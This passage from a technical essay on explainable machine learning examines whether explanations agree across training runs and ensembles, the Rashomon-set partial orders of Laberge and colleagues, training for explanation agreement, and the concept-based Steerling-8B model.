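| excellent, location | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| is, terrific | 1.0 | 2.5 |

If both scores fell by 3.0 without "excellent" and "location" and by 1.0 without the other pair of words, both classifiers would depend more on "excellent" and "location", and B's mask would be wrong about classifier B. If all four drops were about equal, the explainer would have been choosing between equally important pairs. The test works best on classifiers whose training included masked text.

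Passing such a test would still not show that either model has good reasons. Spieker and colleagues point out in their 2025 study of traffic scenes that a car may have two equally good reasons to stop, such as a person on the crossing and a ball rolling into the road. A badly trained model may also stop for a wrong reason, and disagreement between explanations looks the same in both cases. Agreement did not reliably accompany correct predictions either. Among their neural networks, agreement on the full ranking of features was higher for correct predictions than for all predictions together, but agreement on the top features was lower.

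## Can combining several runs give a more trustworthy rationale?

The simplest way to combine runs is to report the share of runs that select each token. These shares are the $\hat p_t$ that the stability index condenses into one number. Suppose we add three new runs, E, F and G, to runs A and B on the hotel review.

| Run | Selected tokens |
|---|---|
| A | great, hotel, excellent, location |
| B | great, hotel, is, terrific |
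| E | excellent, location, is, terrific |
| F | excellent, breakfast, buffet, terrific |
| G | great, breakfast, service, wonderful |

"Great", "excellent" and "terrific" each have a share of 60%. "Hotel", "location", "is" and "breakfast" each have 40%, and "buffet", "service" and "wonderful" each have 20%. The runs lean towards words of praise, which a reader couldn't tell from run A's mask alone.

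The shares also give the best single mask of a fixed size. A mask of the four most frequent tokens (the three at 60% and any one at 40%) contains 55% of a run's tokens on average, the most any four-token mask can. Run A's mask averages 50%, even counting its perfect match with itself, so combining the runs gains little here.

Five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often a token is selected. If three of five runs select a token, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all possible runs that would do so is 15% to 95%. If 60 of 100 runs selected it, the interval would be 50% to 70%.

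### When the majority mask misleads

We can turn the shares back into a rationale by keeping every token that more than half of the runs select, but the result may be a combination that no run selected. Here the rule keeps "great", "excellent" and "terrific", although no run selected all three. Two majorities of five runs always overlap, so any two of these tokens must occur together in at least one run, but all three need not.

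In selective rationalization, this means no predictor based its label on the combined mask, because run B's predictor never received "excellent" and run A's never received "terrific".

The majority mask can also be empty. Suppose two runs select "great", "hotel", "excellent" and "location", two select "breakfast buffet is terrific", and one selects "Service is wonderful" with its full stop. No token has a share above 40%, although each group may be enough to predict the label. Lowering the threshold to 40% would produce a mask of eight tokens, twice as long as any run's. When runs rely on alternative evidence like this, it is better to list the alternatives and how often each occurs. A reader can't recover them from the shares alone, because five runs that each mixed words from several phrases could have the same shares.

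### Averaging the scores of many models

Black and colleagues tested a version of this for attribution scores. They built ensembles of 5, 10, 15 or 20 networks that differed in their seeds or in one training row. Each ensemble labeled an input by majority vote, and its explanation was the average of its members' gradients for the winning class. They used five tabular datasets (on credit, income, brain recordings and drug doses) and two image datasets, but no text.

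For each tabular dataset, the study drew 24 ensembles of each size from a pool of 500 networks and compared the explanations of every pair. Larger ensembles gave more similar explanations, and the study describes the increase as linear. On average, ensembling doubled agreement on key measures.

The growth can't stay linear for long, since a correlation can't exceed 1. If the scores of any two models correlate at $r$ and have the same spread, two separate averages of $n$ models each should correlate at

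$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

This is the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula that Maeda and Lu used for two models. The table applies it to the correlation between single networks on German Credit and to the two French news passages. All values below the first row are predictions.

| Models in each average | French passage 1 | German Credit | French passage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
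| 5 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Averages can therefore agree well even when the individual models hardly agree, so a stable average is a poor guide to which tokens any one model used. On the first French passage, two averages of 20 models should correlate at 0.78, but a single model should correlate with the average of 20 others at only about 0.34.

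An averaged explanation can still accurately explain the ensemble. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) note in *Partial Order in Chaos* that for many attribution methods, including SHAP, averaging the explanations of several models gives exactly the explanation of the averaged model. That explanation doesn't match any single member, so getting a matching one requires deploying the averaged model and running every member.

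With majority voting, the averaged gradients can describe a score that favors a different label from the one the vote chose. For example, if two of three networks give weakly negative scores and the third gives a strongly positive one, the vote is negative but the averaged score may be positive.

Black and colleagues also let an ensemble abstain when its vote was too close. It gave a label only when a vote that lopsided would occur less than 5% of the time if both labels were equally likely. Ensembles of five always abstained, because even a unanimous vote of five would occur 6.25% of the time. Ensembles of 20 abstained on 1.4% to 3.6% of cases in six datasets and on 16.5% in German Credit. Whenever two such ensembles both gave a label in the tests, they gave the same one. Abstaining made the explanations more similar too, most clearly on German Credit, but there it also removed many of the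 hardest cases from the comparison.

### Stating only what all good models support

Laberge and colleagues object that an average still ranks every feature, even where good models contradict each other. In their example, five networks learned a formula in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, play symmetrical roles. For one input, the averaged SHAP scores were 3.90 for $x_1$ and 4.65 for $x_2$, even though the two features were equally important. Four of the networks ranked $x_2$ higher, but the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked $x_1$ higher.

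Their alternative is to make a statement only if every model in the Rashomon set supports it. With $\phi_i(h,x)$ as the score of feature $i$ in model $h$ for input $x$, feature $j$ counts as at least as important as feature $i$ if

$$|\phi_i(h,x)| \le |\phi_j(h,x)| \quad \text{for every model } h \text{ with loss at most } \epsilon.$$

The models must also agree on whether each of the two features raises or lowers the prediction. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. For the five networks, it places $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked against each other, and drops $x_4$ because the networks disagree about its sign. Laberge and colleagues prove that every ranking in the partial order also holds after averaging the scores or the ranks, as long as the averaged models are all in the set.

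The same idea works on the five masks of the hotel review. No run selects "hotel" without "great", "location" without "excellent", or "is" without "terrific", so each word of praise ranks at least as high as its companion in every run. This doesn't give a ranking among the three words of praise. With only five runs, some of this could be luck. If two runs select one token and three select another, there is a 30% chance that both runs selecting the first token also select the second by luck alone.

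Laberge and colleagues require every model to agree before they report a statement. They would withhold a statement even if 999 models supported it and one opposed it, because that one is also a good model. They also point out that a lower threshold could leave gaps in the ranking. Under a 90% rule, "great" could rank above "excellent" and "excellent" above "location", while only 80% of models put "great" above "location". The ranking would then omit that last comparison, even though readers would infer it from the other two.

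The strictness is a bigger problem when researchers can only sample models. If each run independently has a 95% chance of supporting a statement, the chance that every run supports it is 36% with 20 runs and less than 1% with 100. The method's results would then depend on how many runs the researchers did. Laberge and colleagues avoid this problem for additive regression and kernel ridge regression, where they can calculate the most extreme scores over the whole Rashomon set. Their method for random forests covers a large part of the set. They have no such method for neural networks, and suggest instead training a few networks that are as different as possible.

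The drawback is that the method makes fewer statements. One model with $d$ features yields $d$ statements about signs and $d(d-1)/2$ about relative importance, or 78 for the 12 features in the census data on income. Random forests with error rates up to about three percentage points above the best agreed on 54% of the possible statements, so the method withheld nearly half. The true share withheld may be higher, because the comparison covered only forests that used at least 798 of the same 1,000 trees, so any two of them shared at least 596.

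The conclusions that all the runs share can still be useful. Laberge and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and asked why a young Black defendant scored higher than an older white one. The best-fitting model attributed part of the difference to race. Other models whose loss was at most 2% higher gave race the opposite sign, but all of them attributed the difference mainly to age. The models used seven features while COMPAS uses 137, so these results aren't evidence about COMPAS itself.

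### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Agreement between explanations can be informative about the data when nobody has trained for it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared equally accurate models and found that higher agreement was associated with explanations closer to the process that generated the data. Agreement between predictions was a weaker indicator of that closeness.

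Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, instead made agreement part of the training objective. They trained networks on three small tabular datasets and rewarded each network when two methods, gradients and integrated gradients, gave similar explanations of it:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big[\mu\, s + (1-\mu)\,p\big].$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction loss, $s$ is the rank correlation between the two explanations and $p$ is their ordinary correlation. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts, and $\mu$ divides that weight between the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would punish agreement and is presumably a slip.)

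On the California Housing data with $\lambda = 0.5$, the two methods ordered 96% of feature pairs the same way, up from 87%. Agreement also rose for methods outside the objective, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. Random rankings would agree on 50% of pairs, so the chance-corrected agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 0.12 to 0.58.

The cost in accuracy depended on the dataset. These figures are for $\mu = 0.75$, the setting the researchers used most.

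| Dataset | Linear model | Network, $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues call the loss acceptable as long as the network beats a linear model, which is easier to explain. But on California Housing, the network lost about half of its advantage over the linear model at $\lambda = 0.5$.

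The obvious objection to rewarding agreement in training is that agreement is then no longer evidence that the explanations are right. Methods trained to agree will tend to do so whether or not they are right, whereas methods that agree without that pressure may be detecting the same thing in the model. A classifier's labels place almost no restriction on its gradients, so training can greatly change the explanations without changing many predictions. *MGR* has a similar problem because its shared predictor pushes the three generators towards the same tokens.

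Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the explanations agreed only because they had become uninformative. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often a random feature appeared among an explanation's top five. If the explanations had become uninformative, this should have happened more often after training for agreement. Instead, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the Electricity data, and from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing. They conclude that the training doesn't corrupt the explanations.

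The results for California Housing are less reassuring, because random features appeared more often for five of the six methods. For SHAP, the rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. The test is also lenient, because an explanation can leave out random features and still rank the real ones wrongly.

Explanation methods tend to agree on linear models, so the researchers also tested whether the networks had become more like them. As $\lambda$ rose, a linear function did fit the networks' outputs more closely. But when the researchers made networks similarly linear by penalising large weights, agreement hardly improved, so linearity alone doesn't explain the gain.

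The training therefore changes the model as well as the explanations, and some of the agreement may accurately reflect the new model. But it isn't evidence about a normally trained model. The agreement is also between two methods applied to one network, so it doesn't show whether networks trained from different seeds would agree more.

Evidence of faithfulness has to come from a measure that training didn't target. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes this point about image classifiers. Some training methods reward matching explanations for a picture and an altered copy, and researchers often judge the results by whether the explanation covers the region people marked. The paper treats matching explanations, coverage of the marked region and faithfulness as distinct properties, so a gain in one doesn't establish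 a gain in another.

### Fixing the units of explanation before training

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues put their idea of a concept list fixed before training into practice in Steerling-8B. The list has more than 33,000 named concepts, which range from broad themes such as sports to narrow topics such as ranked-choice ballot counting. The model's score for an output token $y$ is then an exact sum,

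$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for.

Researchers often look for concepts in a trained model with sparse autoencoders, networks that break the model's internal activity into separate features. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different seeds find different features, so comparing two of them first requires working out which features correspond. With a fixed list of named concepts, a researcher could directly check whether two runs used the same concept for the same output.

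One run might still base a word in its answer on a concept for hotels and another on a concept for praise. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics compares attributions between runs, so the case for greater stability is based on the design rather than a measurement.

The list also covers only part of the sum. By the paper's measure, concepts accounted for 89% of the size of the output scores after the final stage of training, but that figure includes concepts the model discovered on its own. Those have no names fixed in advance, and a new seed could produce different ones.

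Steerling-8B's design leaves more room for runs to disagree about input tokens. The model scores these tokens using integrated gradients, with the mask token from its training as the baseline. Every run can share this baseline, but the gradients still depend on the weights each run learns, as they did in Zafar and colleagues' retrained classifiers.
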